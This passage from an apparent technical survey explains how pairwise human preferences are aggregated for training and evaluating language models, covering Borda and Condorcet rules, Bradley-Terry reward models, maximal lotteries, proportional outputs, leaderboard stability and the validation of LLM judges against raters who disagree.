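| People who prefer A | Raters who choose A | Four raters disagree, without slips | Four raters disagree, with slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 0% | 34% |
| 80% | 74% | 59% | 70% |
| 60% | 58% | 84% | 86% |

Slips create the most false disagreement where everyone has the same preference. They also make it hard to interpret the 39% of MultiPref pairs that were contested. In the study of language tasks mentioned at the start, raters contradicted themselves about 25% of the time, which implies a slip rate of about 15%. At that rate, four people with identical preferences would disagree on 47% of pairs. Those tasks weren't choices between chatbot answers, so the true slip rate for MultiPref may be much lower.

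As long as e is below one half and equal for both answers, slips don't change which answer wins a large vote, but they pull the shares towards an even split. A project that wants the distribution of opinion can estimate e by asking some raters to judge the same pairs again after a delay. If they choose differently a fraction c of the time, then c = 2e(1−e), and the corrected share is

$$p=\frac{s-e}{1-2e}$$

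For example, if raters contradict themselves on 18% of repeated pairs (c = 18%), then e is 10%, and an observed share of 74% is corrected to 80%. With about 100 repeated choices, spread over many raters and pairs, the estimate of c would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

This correction suits misclicks and careless reading, but not people who are torn between the two answers. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that developers can reasonably use. If the target is the chance that a user will prefer A on a given day, the uncorrected share is the better label for these people. Researchers would need to ask raters why they change their minds, since repeated choices only show how often they do.

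## Turning comparisons into one ranking: Borda, Condorcet and lotteries

A chatbot can answer the same prompt in many ways, so developers have to combine many comparisons into one ranking. Voting rules that agree when there are only two answers can pick different winners when there are more, even if the raters' preferences stay the same.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank the colours red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Blue wins a plurality vote because three of the five people rank it first. It also beats both red and green by three votes to two in head-to-head votes, which makes it the Condorcet winner, an option that a majority prefers to each of the others.

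The Borda count gives an option one point each time a rater ranks it above another option:

| | Points against red | Points against blue | Points against green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | – | 3 | 6 |
| Green | 0 | 2 | – | 2 |

Red wins the Borda count, although most people prefer blue to red, because red gets five points for beating green and blue gets only three. If the same people ranked only red and blue, blue would win by three points to two.

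### Why reward models follow the Borda count

A Bradley-Terry reward model gives each answer y a score $r_y$ and predicts that a rater will prefer y to z with probability $\sigma(r_y-r_z)$, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. Developers choose the scores that make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that, under ideal conditions, these scores put the answers in the same order as the Borda count. According to Halpern and colleagues, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the model's main equation in 1929, in a paper on scoring tournaments.

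Suppose that raters compare every pair equally often, and let $P_{yz}$ be the share who prefer y to z. The best scores maximise

$$\sum_{y\neq z}P_{yz}\log\sigma(r_y-r_z)$$

At the maximum, a small change in any one score makes no difference to this sum. The derivative with respect to $r_y$ is the sum of $P_{yz}-\sigma(r_y-r_z)$ over all other answers z. Setting it to zero gives

$$\sum_{z\neq y}\sigma(r_y-r_z)=\sum_{z\neq y}P_{yz}$$

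The right side is y's Borda score divided by the number of raters, and the left side is the model's prediction of that quantity. Adding one half to both sides, as if each answer also tied with itself, makes the left side the same increasing function of reward for every answer. So an answer with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

In the colour example, the fitted scores are about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green. They lead to these predictions:

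| Pair | Raters who prefer the first colour | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |

All three predictions are wrong, but each colour's errors cancel. For example, red's two win rates add up to 140% in both columns. The model can't match every pair because it has only one score per colour. Red's unanimous win over green raises its score, so the model predicts that red also beats blue.

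### Uneven sampling and limited models

The proof assumes that there is plenty of data, that raters compare every pair equally often and that the model can give each answer any score. If raters compare some pairs more often than others, the ranking can change. In the colour example, red and blue tie if half of all comparisons are red against blue, a quarter are red against green and a quarter are blue against green. If more than half are red against blue, blue comes first.

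Near-duplicates have a similar effect. If raters also compare several shades of green and feel the same about all of them, each new shade increases red's lead over blue. Halpern and colleagues consider this a natural problem for language models, because developers often sample the candidate answers from a model, and many may be paraphrases of one another. They describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, though it depends on how the developer measures closeness.

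Real reward models also can't score each answer independently, because the same parameters produce every score. Suppose everyone ranks a 300-word answer first, a 100-word answer second and a 200-word answer third. A model that can use only length will learn that longer is better, since two of the three pairwise comparisons favour the longer answer. It will then rank the 200-word answer above the 100-word one, contradicting everyone's preference. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that models with several features can also contradict a unanimous preference.

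If the developers train a reward model on only the majority label for each pair, it ranks answers by the number of head-to-head votes they win, a method called the Copeland rule. Blue wins two of these votes, red one and green none, so the model favours blue. Training on the same five raters' individual choices instead produces a model that favours red.

### The case for Borda

Maura-Rivero and colleagues call red's victory counterintuitive, but it can be defended because everyone ranks red first or second, while two people out of five rank blue last. The Borda count favours answers with broad support over those that a narrow majority loves and everyone else dislikes. Halpern and colleagues note the classic objection that this can favour bland answers over distinctive ones.

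Whether red is the better compromise depends on how strongly people feel, which rankings don't record. Suppose each person could score the colours from 0 to 10. Both sets of scores below fit the original rankings.

| | Two people (red, green, blue) | Three people (blue, red, green) | Average for red | Average for blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people hate blue | 10, 9, 0 | 10, 9, 0 | 9.4 | 6.0 |
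| Three people hate red | 10, 9, 8 | 10, 1, 0 | 4.6 | 9.2 |

Red is the better choice for the group in the first case and blue in the second. The Borda count picks red both times, and a Condorcet method picks blue both times.

### Cycles

Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner at all. Maura-Rivero and colleagues show this with three people:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | red | blue | green |
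| Bob | green | red | blue |
| Carla | blue | green | red |

Red beats blue, blue beats green, and green beats red, each by two votes to one. The majority's preferences form a cycle even though each person's ranking is consistent. Under the Borda count, all three colours tie with three points each.

In practice, small irregularities in the data break the tie. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) points out that the winner can depend on which pairs the raters compared. If nobody compares red with green, a Bradley-Terry model learns only that red usually beats blue and blue usually beats green. It therefore ranks red first and predicts that people will choose red over green 80% of the time, although two of the three people prefer green. Leaving out a different pair would put a different colour first.

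Cycles are fairly rare with few options, even when opinions are random. If three people rank three answers at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or about 6%, form a cycle. But the risk grows with the number of answers. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) shows that as the number of answers grows, the probability of at least one cycle approaches certainty and that of a Condorcet winner falls towards zero. With three raters, a hundred times as many answers makes a Condorcet winner roughly ten times less likely.

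These results also cover raters who share a limited preference for some answers. Real raters may agree much more than these results allow, since nearly everyone prefers a clear, correct answer to a garbled one. A cycle among bad answers does no harm if one good answer beats them all.

Some kinds of disagreement can't cause a cycle. Suppose raters differ only in the length they prefer, and each likes an answer less the further its length is from their ideal. Social choice theorists call such preferences single-peaked. If the number of raters is odd, the favourite answer of the rater with the median ideal length beats every other answer. Length was the most common cause of disagreement in the chatbot comparisons Zhang and colleagues examined, but cycles become possible once raters also weigh other qualities, such as format or accuracy.

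Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, looked for cycles in HELM MMLU, a benchmark that tests 23 language models on 57 subjects. They treated measurements such as accuracy and speed, rather than people, as the voters. In formal logic, for example, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and output length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and output length. At least one such cycle appeared in 51 of the 57 subjects. In 44 subjects, adding another model reversed the Borda order of two models already on the list.

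One cycle per subject is easy to find when there are so many combinations of models and measurements to search. Accuracy and speed may also conflict more than people's opinions do. In the same benchmark, 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations had single-peaked rankings in every subject.

Pásztor and colleagues cite studies that found cycles in people's choices and others that found cycles in labels from language models. A dataset with only one pair of answers per prompt can't reveal cycles, because a cycle needs at least three answers.

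### Lotteries and Nash learning

A maximal lottery deals with a cycle by choosing among the answers at random, with carefully chosen probabilities. It is the solution to a game in which two players each name a colour and a randomly chosen rater decides which is better. A player who always names red will usually lose to one who names green. The maximal lottery is a mixture of colours that no opponent can beat on average. In symbols,

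$$\sum_y p_y\,(P_{yz}-P_{zy})\ge 0\quad\text{for every answer } z$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of naming y. The difference in brackets is the margin by which raters prefer y to z, and in the three-person cycle it is always one third in one direction or the other.

Against an opponent who always names red, the mixture gains when it names green and loses when it names blue, so it has to name green at least as often as blue. Similarly, an opponent who always names blue forces it to name red at least as often as green, and one who always names green forces it to name blue at least as often as red. All three conditions hold only if each colour has a probability of one third.

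Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model to play this game. Developers replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers and predicts what share of people prefer the first. The language model competes against versions of itself, and training reinforces the answers that win. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the ideal solution is the maximal lottery.

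The probabilities don't have to match how popular each answer is. Suppose that 40% of people share Ana's ranking, 35% share Carla's and 25% share Bob's. The cycle remains, but the margins are no longer equal. According to a formula in Pásztor and colleagues' paper, each colour's probability is the margin between the other two:

| Colour | First choice of | Average win rate (Borda) | Maximal lottery |
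|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 40% | 52.5% | 50% |
| Blue | 35% | 55% | 20% |
| Green | 25% | 42.5% | 30% |

The Borda count would pick blue every time, while the lottery picks blue least often. Green is the least popular first choice, but the lottery picks it more often than blue because green beats red.

Halpern and colleagues describe a theoretical advantage of the lottery. They assume that each rater's satisfaction with an answer lies between 0 and 1 and that raters follow a Bradley-Terry model with sensitivity η, where a higher η means that raters more reliably choose the answer they like better. For large η, the best answer could, in the worst case, give people at least about η times as much satisfaction as the Borda winner, and possibly on the order of η² times as much. The maximal lottery lowers this worst-case ratio to about η/2, and no method can guarantee a lower ratio if each rater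 makes only one comparison. The result doesn't show which method does better with ordinary preferences.

### Experiments with trained models

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model they trained to name a favourite colour. They drew 2,048 comparisons from each simulated population and used them for both standard RLHF and a form of Nash learning.

| Simulated population | Model trained with RLHF | Model trained with Nash learning |
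|---|---|---|
| Five people, three colours | red nearly always | blue nearly always |
| Same people, without green | blue nearly always | blue nearly always |
| Three-person cycle | one colour (green in this run) | each colour about a third of the time |

The models behaved as the theory predicts, and removing green reversed the RLHF model's choice but not the other model's. The experiment can't show that people would prefer a chatbot trained this way, because the answers were single words and the raters were simulated.

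Pásztor and colleagues used longer answers and real ratings. They trained a preference model on HelpSteer2, the dataset of helpfulness scores described earlier, and used it to compare versions of another small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. By this measure, the Nash version beat the RLHF version 61% of the time. However, the same preference model had guided the Nash training, and no people judged the results.

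They also propose a variant that helps individual users when opinions form a cycle. The language model gives one answer, then a second that most people would prefer to the first. In the three-person cycle, someone whose favourite is red has a 67% chance of seeing it within two answers, compared with 56% if the model draws both at random. Three answers always include all three colours, while three random draws include red 70% of the time. In the experiment, the preference model favoured the second answer over the Nash version's answer 59% of the time.

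### When 51% support becomes 100% of outputs

If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery gives it a probability of 100%. Every other answer loses to it on average, so there is no reason to mix in others. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, Nash learning produces a mixture only when no Condorcet winner exists.

In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object to this result. If 51% of people prefer one of two answers, both RLHF and Nash learning give that answer every time when fully optimised. If two people in a hundred then switch their preference from that answer to the other, the chatbot always gives the other answer instead.

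Developers usually soften this effect by penalising the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the trained RLHF model's probability of giving answer y is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\beta r_y}$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$ is the original model's probability and β sets how strongly training favours the reward. With 51% support, the two answers' scores differ by only 0.04. If the original model gave them equally often, the preferred answer makes up 51% of outputs at β = 1, 60% at β = 10 and 98% at β = 100. A moderate penalty can therefore keep the minority's answer in use, but how often it appears depends on β and the original model as well as on the raters.

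### Proportional outputs

Kim and colleagues propose a method that tries to give each answer as often as people rank it first. Comparisons don't reveal first choices directly, but they do set an upper limit. Everyone who ranks blue first also prefers it in every head-to-head vote, so blue's first-choice share can't exceed its lowest share in any of those votes. The method calculates this limit for each answer,

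$$u_y=\min_{z\neq y}P_{yz}$$

and makes the outputs proportional to the limits.

In the five-person example, the limits are 40% for red, 60% for blue and zero for green. They add up to 100%, so the chatbot says red 40% of the time and blue 60% of the time, which matches people's first choices. The limits also give the correct shares in both versions of the cycle and in the 51–49 split. With more answers, the limits often add up to more than 100%, and the method can guarantee each answer only a fraction of its first-choice share.

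The method can't also satisfy the Condorcet principle. That would require giving every output to a Condorcet winner with 51% of first choices, leaving nothing for the other 49% of people. Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting that gradually moves the outputs from proportional shares towards the Condorcet winner.

One test compared RLHF, Nash learning and a proportional method using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. A random person would prefer RLHF's recommendation to a randomly chosen film about 78% of the time, and Nash learning's about 77% of the time, but neither method ever recommended some people's favourites. The proportional method's recommendation was preferred only 60% of the time, but each film's chance of being recommended was at least 49% of the share of people who ranked it first.

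A language model had more trouble matching raters' first choices. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on comparisons of ten colours by 1,000 simulated raters. With their proportional method, the model chose the worst-served colour at only 9% of the rate at which raters ranked it first. A standard method that trains directly on comparisons almost never produced its worst-served colour, but it won 86% of head-to-head comparisons with the original model, against 62% for the proportional method. The two methods differed much less on longer answers, although that test was noisier because GPT-4.1 supplied the preferences and sorted the answers into groups.

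Proportional outputs have a drawback for users too. If the chatbot always says blue, three of the five people (60%) get their favourite. If it says blue 60% of the time and red 40%, a randomly chosen person gets their favourite only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), though the two people who prefer red now have a 40% chance instead of none. This trade-off may be worthwhile for poems or gift ideas, where people's preferences are the target. When the target is a hidden fact, such as the correct dose of a medicine, giving a 49% minority's answer 49% of the time would make no sense.

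### LMArena's leaderboard

LMArena, a public website, uses comparisons to rank language models rather than individual answers. A user enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and chooses the better one. *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, by Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, describes how the site fits a Bradley-Terry model to these votes. The site selects pairs of models that will help make the scores more precise, so some pairs appear more often than others. It corrects for this by weighting each vote by the inverse of how often it selects that pair. With enough votes, the ranking should therefore be close to the Borda order.

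A single ranking may serve users badly if they want different things. Haghtalab and colleagues compare two imaginary electorates that rank six models, a to f. In the first, 60% of users rank the models from a to f and 40% rank them in reverse. In the second, ten groups of equal size have different rankings, but all put f fourth.

| Users' favourite model | First electorate | Second electorate |
|---|---|---|
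| a | 60% | 50% |
| b | – | 30% |
| c | – | 20% |
| f | 40% | – |

For every pair of models, 60% of users in each electorate prefer the one with the earlier letter. Bradley-Terry therefore gives both electorates the same ranking, from a to f. If users try the top three models, everyone in the second electorate finds their favourite, but 40% of the first electorate find only the three models they like least.

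More votes of the same kind wouldn't help, because the electorates differ in which choices came from the same person. Kim and colleagues' proportional method can't distinguish them either. It would give model a 23% of the outputs and each of the other five 15%, even though nobody in the first electorate ranks b, c, d or e first. A leaderboard's operators would need several comparisons from each user to learn that the people who prefer f to a also prefer it to b and c.

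Haghtalab and colleagues use local stability to judge whether a list leaves out too many people. A list of k models is locally stable unless more than 1/k of users prefer the same outside model to every model on the list. In the first electorate, the top three (a, b and c) are unstable because 40% of users, more than a third, prefer f to all of them. Replacing c with f would fix this. The top two (a and b) are stable because 40% is below the 50% limit for a list of two. A short list can therefore meet the standard and still leave out a large minority.

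To test the idea on more realistic preferences, they used LMArena data on 20 leading models. They ranked the models separately for each of the 20 largest prompt categories, then simulated users whose preferences varied around those rankings. When users stayed close to their category's ranking, the Bradley-Terry top four and top five were both unstable. With more variation, only the top five was unstable. With a great deal of variation, every list was stable because there were no longer any large groups with similar preferences.

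The simulation shows that differences between categories could be large enough to make LMArena's ranking unstable. It doesn't show how many real users the ranking serves badly, because LMArena's data doesn't contain any user's full ranking of 20 models. A person who asks for both code and poems may also want a different model for each, which a single ranking can't provide.

Haghtalab and colleagues' alternative builds the list in stages. It chooses a few models that suit many users, then adds models for the users whom these don't suit. All the lists it produced in the LMArena simulation were stable, but the mathematical guarantee is much weaker. For one version of the method, it limits the group that prefers an outside model to about 64/k of users, where k is the length of the list. That limit is above 100% for a top five or even a top 20, so it rules out nothing for lists that short.

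The new ranking also means something different. In the first electorate, f would move into the top three even though it loses every head-to-head comparison by 60% to 40%. A company that can offer only one model would still need to know that a wins the head-to-head comparisons, but a user looking for three models to try would do better with a list that includes f. The site also couldn't apply the method to votes it has already collected, because it would have to choose which models to show each user based on that user's earlier answers.

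## Checking automated judges against human raters who disagree

Collecting human votes on every new version of a chatbot is slow and expensive, so developers often have another language model rate the answers. Before relying on this LLM judge, they usually test it on a sample that people have also rated. They combine the human ratings of each answer into a gold label, then choose the judge that matches the gold labels most often. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied what happens to this choice when an answer has more than one defensible rating.

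### One answer or all that apply

Suppose 100 readers consider whether the earlier comment, "Nobody wants to hear from your kind", is toxic. Ten accept only "toxic" as an answer, thirty accept only "not toxic", and the other sixty think both answers are reasonable because "your kind" is ambiguous.

Most surveys use forced choice, where each rater must pick one answer. If fifty of the sixty undecided readers give the writer the benefit of the doubt, "toxic" gets 20 votes and "not toxic" gets 80. If readers could select every answer they consider reasonable, 70 would select "toxic" and 90 "not toxic". Guerdan and colleagues call each reader's selection a response set.

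Suppose a developer runs two LLM judges on the comment many times. Judge A finds each answer, or both, reasonable as often as the readers do, but usually picks "toxic" when it must choose one. Judge B never finds both answers reasonable.

| What the developer compares | Readers | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice, most common answer | not toxic | toxic | not toxic |
| Forced choice, share for "toxic" | 20% | 60% | 20% |
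| All that apply, answers that at least half accept | both | both | not toxic |
| All that apply, share accepting "toxic" | 70% | 70% | 20% |

The first and third rows use hard aggregation, which reduces each answer's ratings to a yes or no. The other two use soft aggregation, which keeps the shares. Each row has its own measures of agreement. For the first row, developers use kappa or the hit rate, which is the share of items on which the judge's most common answer matches the readers'. For the second, they can use the Kullback-Leibler or Jensen-Shannon measures from the discussion of ambiguous sentences. Judge B gets a perfect score on all four measures.

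For the last row, adding up the squared differences across both answers gives 0 for judge A and 0.26 for judge B. Both judges pass on coverage, a more lenient measure that checks only whether enough readers accept the judge's single answer.

Soft labels don't solve the problem, because they record only how often raters chose each answer. If 20 readers had accepted only "toxic" and 80 only "not toxic", the forced-choice shares would have been the same. Guerdan and colleagues express this as

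$$O=F\,E\,\theta$$

where θ contains the share of raters who would accept each possible set of answers on careful reflection. The matrix E adds their mistakes, F describes how they choose when they accept more than one answer, and O contains the shares that the survey records. In the example nobody makes a mistake, and one in six of the undecided readers chooses "toxic", so the recorded share is 0.10 + 0.60/6 = 0.20. Guerdan and colleagues prove that even without mistakes, O is enough to work out θ only if every possible set has its own option. Adding "both are reasonable" to the survey would be enough here.

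Judge A suits a site that wants to hide any comment most readers could reasonably consider toxic, but judge B is better for a researcher counting the comments that most readers would call toxic if they had to decide. Raters also commit less when they accept an answer than when they choose one, and some may select both answers to avoid a difficult decision.

### How the label selects the judge

The first version of the study tested five language models on Civil Comments, a public dataset of comments that people had rated for toxicity. Each rater had to choose a single answer, so nobody knows what share of those who chose a milder answer would also have accepted "toxic". Guerdan and colleagues called this share β and tried several values. If a share p of raters chose "toxic", the share who would accept it is p + β(1−p). They counted a comment as toxic if at least half of raters would accept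 that label. At β = 0.3, a comment counts as toxic if at least about 29% of raters chose "toxic".

The table shows how often two of the judges, both since replaced by newer models, made the same decision as the human raters.

| Judge | β = 0 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 61% | 66% | 68% | 55% | 42% |
| Mistral Small | 6% | 26% | 52% | 84% | 100% |

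Selecting a judge by hit rate gave Claude Sonnet 3.5 for every value of β, because changing β doesn't change anyone's forced choice. Claude was the best available judge up to β = 0.2, but from 0.3 onwards Mistral Small matched people's decisions far more often.

Mistral Small's scores look like those of a judge that calls almost every comment toxic. Such a judge would agree with people on 6% of comments when they consider 6% toxic, and on all comments when they consider all of them toxic. The reversal in the table may therefore show only that a very strict judge scores well against a very strict standard.

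The right value of β is also uncertain. Guerdan and colleagues estimated it from the models' own answers and got values from 0.04 to 0.44. The two models closest to the human ratings had values above 0.3, which makes a high β plausible but doesn't show that people would answer the same way. Collecting response sets would remove the need to estimate β.

No measure picked a good judge in every column. At β = 0, squared error on response sets would have selected Mistral Small, which matched 6% of people's decisions. For existing forced-choice data, Guerdan and colleagues recommend the Jensen-Shannon measure because it worked reliably across their tests.

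The final version of the study covers eleven rating tasks and nine language models. In the worst case, the judge selected by the usual method performed 31% worse than the one selected with response sets. The gap can be zero when few items have more than one reasonable rating, or when people and models break ties in the same way. According to the study's software documentation, a project that already has forced-choice ratings can reconstruct the response sets reasonably well after collecting both kinds of rating for about 100 items.

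Guerdan and colleagues also simulated raters and judges to see how many ratings a validation sample needs. With one forced-choice rating per item, the decision to allow or block an answer differed from the whole population's decision on 30% of items. Collecting three ratings per item instead of one improved the choice of judge more than using a better agreement measure did. When the survey offered an option for every possible set, one rating per item worked as well as three without those options.

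In the simulation, careless mistakes by the human raters mattered less than expected, even when 30% of ratings contained one. Such mistakes affect every judge's score, so they often leave the ranking of the judges unchanged. But each simulated judge was a randomly altered copy of the human population. A real judge may share a bias with careless raters, such as preferring longer answers, and their mistakes would then favour it.

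### Physicians and the HealthBench grader

OpenAI's HealthBench tests chatbots' answers to health questions by having an LLM judge check them against physicians' criteria. To validate the judge, physicians read conversations and marked whether an answer met a given criterion. This check uses 34 "consensus criteria", which several physicians had backed.

Agreeing that a criterion matters did not lead physicians to agree on which answers meet it. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analyses 60,896 of these judgements, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

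Cases averaged about two judgements each, so most disagreements must be one-to-one ties. A vote can't produce a gold label for a tie, so it makes sense to compare the judge with individual physicians. Physicians agreed with one another between 55% and 75% of the time, and the judge's agreement with physicians fell in the same range. These percentages probably don't measure raw agreement over all cases, because physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, which would make raw agreement about 77%.

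A judge that agrees with physicians as often as they agree with each other is not necessarily as good as a physician. Suppose that two physicians assess each case and agree on 77.5% of them. On the other 22.5%, any answer matches one physician and contradicts the other. The highest possible agreement with a randomly chosen physician is therefore about 89% (77.5% plus half of 22.5%), which a judge reaches by being right about every undisputed case.

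If a judge agrees with physicians 77.5% of the time, as often as they agree with each other, it must disagree with both physicians on about one in seven of the cases where they agree. Some of those disagreements could be serious mistakes that no physician would make. These mistakes don't show up in the average agreement rate, but they would in a separate score for undisputed cases, as in the comparison of radiologists and AI models on chest X-rays.

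Disagreement among raters also complicates the common claim that LLM judges agree with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agree with one another. Even a better judge cannot agree with everyone when people are divided. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* cites this result and raises the possibility that the task, rather than the judge, limits agreement.

### The spread of a single judge's scores

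An LLM judge can also give the same material different ratings on different runs. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) measured how much these ratings vary. Developers can average several runs or use the probabilities the model assigns to each possible score before it produces one.

Suppose a judge rates two answers from 1 to 5. It gives the first a 55% probability of a 4 and 45% of a 5, and the second a 55% probability of a 4 and 45% of a 3. If the developer keeps only the most likely score, both answers get a 4, but averaging gives them 4.45 and 3.55. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that the average worked better than the most likely score in all their tests.

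This gain comes from using more of the information in the judge's output, which doesn't correct a judge that consistently scores longer answers higher. *LLMs Judging LLMs* draws a similar distinction between random variation in the scores and uncertainty about how good the judge is. A margin of error based only on repeated scores leaves out the uncertainty about the judge.

### Panels of judges

Using several different models as judges should help less when they share weaknesses. An answer's length, style and position on the page can influence many kinds of LLM judges, and models that learned from similar text may share other errors. In Kohli's study of sentence pairs, the votes of nine models were equivalent to only 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes.

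That result implies a correlation of roughly 0.36 between two models' errors. At that level, three models are worth 1.7 independent votes, and adding more models can never raise that above 2.8. Kohli's task had three fixed answers, so the correlation may differ when models compare long answers.

Some methods try to improve on a plain vote by giving better judges more weight, without using human labels. SkillAggregation learns how far to trust each judge from the judges' own verdicts and lets this trust vary with the question. BT-sigma extends the Bradley-Terry model by also estimating how sharply each judge distinguishes between answers. In a model of this kind, judge j prefers answer y to answer z with probability

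$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(r_y-r_z)}}$$

where r is an answer's score and $a_j$ is the judge's sensitivity. If two answers' scores differ by 1, a judge with a sensitivity of 3 picks the better one 95% of the time, and a judge with a sensitivity of 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. A judge whose choices fit no consistent ranking gets a low sensitivity and has little influence on the scores.

These weights are only as reliable as the pattern of agreement they are based on. Suppose a panel has five judges and each question has two possible answers. Three judges are versions of the same model and always give the same answer, which is right 75% of the time. The other two are each right 85% of the time, independently of each other and of the first three.

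| How the developer combines the five judges | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 75% |
| Weights estimated from agreement with the majority | 75% |
| One vote for the three copies and one for each of the others | 91% |

The three copies decide every majority vote, so they always agree with the result. A method that starts from the vote, as the Dawid-Skene model usually does, therefore estimates that they are right 100% of the time. It estimates that the two better judges are right only 67.5% of the time, because that is how often they agree with the copies. Real models are rarely exact copies, so the effect should usually be weaker.

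Checking the judges against human labels would correct the weights. With about 200 labelled questions, the expected difference between a judge with 75% accuracy and one with 85% would be about 2.5 times its standard error. This works only if the questions have correct answers that people can supply. For questions of preference, the developer first has to decide whose preferences the judges should match.

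### Removing cycles

LLM judges' comparisons can also form cycles. The PGED method combines several models' preferences into one network, with an arrow from the winner of each comparison to the loser. It then removes arrows until no cycle remains, trying to remove those with the least total support, and derives a ranking from the arrows that are left.

If nine judges prefer A to B by 7–2, B to C by 6–3 and C to A by 5–4, no ranking can match all three majorities. Ignoring the majority for C over A gives the ranking A, B, C. This overrules five judges on that pair, while ignoring either of the other majorities would overrule six or seven.

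The repair makes sense when errors cause the cycle, as might happen if one judge contradicts itself or several judges make random mistakes. In a cycle like the one between Ana, Bob and Carla, the repair would hide a real conflict.

### Agreement among models and human opinion

A developer might hope to use the split among several models as a cheap substitute for a soft label from human raters. If all nine model judges label a comment toxic, the developer might infer that nearly all people would agree.

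If nine accurate judges each try to predict the most common human answer, all nine should give the majority's answer whether people split 55 to 45 or 95 to 5. The better the judges are at this task, the less you can learn from their votes about the size of the minority. Shared training makes this worse, since models can agree because they learned the same convention. Models can also split over an awkwardly worded question that people find easy.

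In the study of text categories mentioned earlier, experts disagreed more on the texts that divided the models, so a project could use a panel of models to decide which items need more human raters. Estimating what share of people would give each answer is much harder. For that, a developer needs human ratings of at least some items, and should compare the models' shares with the human shares, not only with the majority label.

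### Rankings that survive a change of raters

Developers often care less about individual ratings than about which system ranks first. In *STABLEVAL*, Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026) propose a method that makes the ranking depend less on who rated the answers. The method estimates each rater's error rates as the Dawid-Skene model does, but it keeps the probabilities for each answer's label instead of reducing them to a single label.

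For example, the model might estimate a 55% chance that an answer is correct, a 25% chance that it is partly correct and a 20% chance that it is wrong. If a correct answer earns one point and a partly correct one earns half a point, STABLEVAL gives this answer 0.675 points. A single label of "correct" would give it 1. A small change in the estimated probabilities changes an answer's score only slightly, whereas a changed label can move it from 1 to 0. A system's score is the average over all its answers.

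Bonagiri and colleagues measure stability by removing raters at random and comparing the new ranking with the one from all raters, using Kendall's tau. They tested STABLEVAL, the Dawid-Skene model and a majority vote on four sets of human ratings:

| Ratings | Result |
|---|---|
| MT-Bench: six chatbots, 65 raters | STABLEVAL most stable, majority vote least |
| ConvAbuse: abuse in conversations with two chatbots, 8 raters | all three perfectly stable |
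| QAGS: factual accuracy of summaries from two systems, 169 raters | all three perfectly stable |
| MSLR: medical summaries, few raters | STABLEVAL slightly less stable than the others |

The two perfect results are weak evidence about the methods, because two systems can be ranked in only two ways. On ConvAbuse, where raters were unanimous on 78.4% of answers, the three methods also produced the same ranking. STABLEVAL therefore showed an advantage on only one of the four datasets. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that it helps mainly when raters disagree a lot.

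Raters were unanimous on only 16.6% of the MT-Bench answers, but some of this disagreement may be artificial. The original raters compared pairs of answers, and the researchers converted each choice into ratings of correct, partly correct or incorrect. There are 6,710 ratings, about twice the number of comparisons in the dataset, so each comparison seems to have produced one rating for each answer. If an answer beat one from a weak chatbot and lost to one from a strong chatbot, it would then have one "correct" and one "incorrect" rating, even if everyone agreed about both comparisons. STABLEVAL would count this as disagreement between raters.

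In simulations with known correct ratings, the Dawid-Skene model estimated the systems' scores most accurately, followed by STABLEVAL and then the majority vote. The choice of method had little effect on the order of the systems, and all three methods ranked them with at least 98.8% accuracy even when up to 40% of the simulated raters were deliberately wrong. The differences between the methods grew when the systems were close in quality, but choosing the wrong system also matters least to a developer in that case.

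Bonagiri and colleagues offer two proofs in favour of their method, STABLEVAL, over majority voting, but the proofs assume different conditions. The first shows that a majority vote can be unstable when a single vote decides some item and the systems' scores are close. The second shows that STABLEVAL becomes perfectly stable as the number of items grows without limit, if its model of the raters is correct. In a real dataset, which has a limited number of items, removing a rater can change STABLEVAL's ranking too.

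Keeping the probabilities also doesn't preserve a division of opinion, because STABLEVAL's probabilities describe uncertainty about one correct rating, not the share of people who hold each view. In the earlier example of ten raters who applied two definitions of toxicity, STABLEVAL would give comments that split the raters seven to three almost the same score as comments they all agreed on. Bonagiri and colleagues warn that such a model can hide legitimate minority views.

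They also suggest using the method for panels of LLM judges, but note that shared training could violate its assumption that raters err independently. With the five-judge panel above, the method would probably give the three copies the most weight. Removing one judge at random would then seldom change the ranking, so it would look stable even if the copies' shared errors had put the wrong system first.
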